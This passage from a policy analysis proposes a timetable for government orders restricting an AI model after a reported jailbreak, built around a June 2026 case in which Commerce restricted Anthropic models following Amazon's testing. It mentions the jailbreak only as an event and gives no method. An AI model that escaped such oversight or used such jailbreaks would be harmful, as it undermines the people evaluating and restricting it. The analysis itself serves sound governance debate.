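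The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered Amazon's finding, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune may introduce another bill, but they had not released a draft when Semafor reported on their plans. The FRONTIER Act may also change, as Trahan outlined a revision in November that would let states keep stronger protections. The new text had not appeared by 26 November.

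### A short restriction, then a reply

The main objection to any challenge is that it takes time, while a dangerous jailbreak can spread within hours. Officials could address this by restricting the model immediately on a plausible report of severe harm, then lifting the restriction unless the evidence holds up under challenge. The first step can require less proof because even a modest probability of a severe flaw can justify a brief pause.

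The first order should be as narrow as the danger allows. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular uses or require particular safeguards. Fable 5 already sent some risky questions to a weaker model, so officials could have asked Anthropic to send all requests about software flaws there while it investigated. Programmers would have lost part of the product, but other users could have kept using it.

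The second stage needs firm deadlines. The table shows one possible timetable, applied to June 2026.

| Deadline | What the procedure requires | Date in June | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Written notice of the danger, the kind of evidence and the conditions for lifting the order | Friday 12 | The Commerce letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary |
| 24 hours | Usable evidence for the developer; the full file and the source's name for a neutral reviewer | Saturday 13 | Anthropic had a report that it believed was the basis for the order |
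| 5 days | The developer's reply, plus a second evaluator's retest and comparison with other models | Wednesday 17 | Security experts had protested, mostly without seeing the report |
| 7 days | A written decision to lift, narrow or extend the order | Friday 19 | Four members of Congress had asked for the evidence the day before |
| 10 days | Automatic end, unless the reviewer confirms a severe danger or needs one short extension | Monday 22 | Both models were still unavailable |

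Without the automatic end, delay can make a temporary order permanent. But if the second evaluator lacks staff, a dangerous model could return before anyone has finished testing it. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint, under which the government's tests matter only if CAISI can keep up with new releases. One extension of perhaps a week would allow time for a difficult test. The FRONTIER Act includes a useful protection against abuse, barring a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

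The Act's timetable would have been too slow to help much in June. If the Act had covered Fable 5 and Anthropic had requested a hearing on 13 June, the Secretary could have waited until 13 July to decide. A separate request to lift the order would have required an answer by 27 June, three days before the government lifted the controls. But Anthropic would have received the reasons with the order, and congressional committees would have had a copy by 15 June.

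The faster timetable could have produced a decision on Fable 5 eleven days before the controls ended. The comparison with weaker models would have been central, and an outsider would have run it. A neutral reviewer could also have asked the five other companies what they had tested. Amazon's name might still have leaked.

Fable 5 might not have returned by 19 June. If the reviewer had found a severe danger, Anthropic would have needed to finish its new filter first. Officials might also have rejected the comparison because they cared about the ability itself, however many other models had it, but the procedure would at least have made them give that reason in writing.

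If officials restricted Mythos 5 partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access, retesting the jailbreak would not have settled whether the restriction was justified either. Officials would have had to notify Anthropic separately of that suspicion, and the company could then have responded with its access records.
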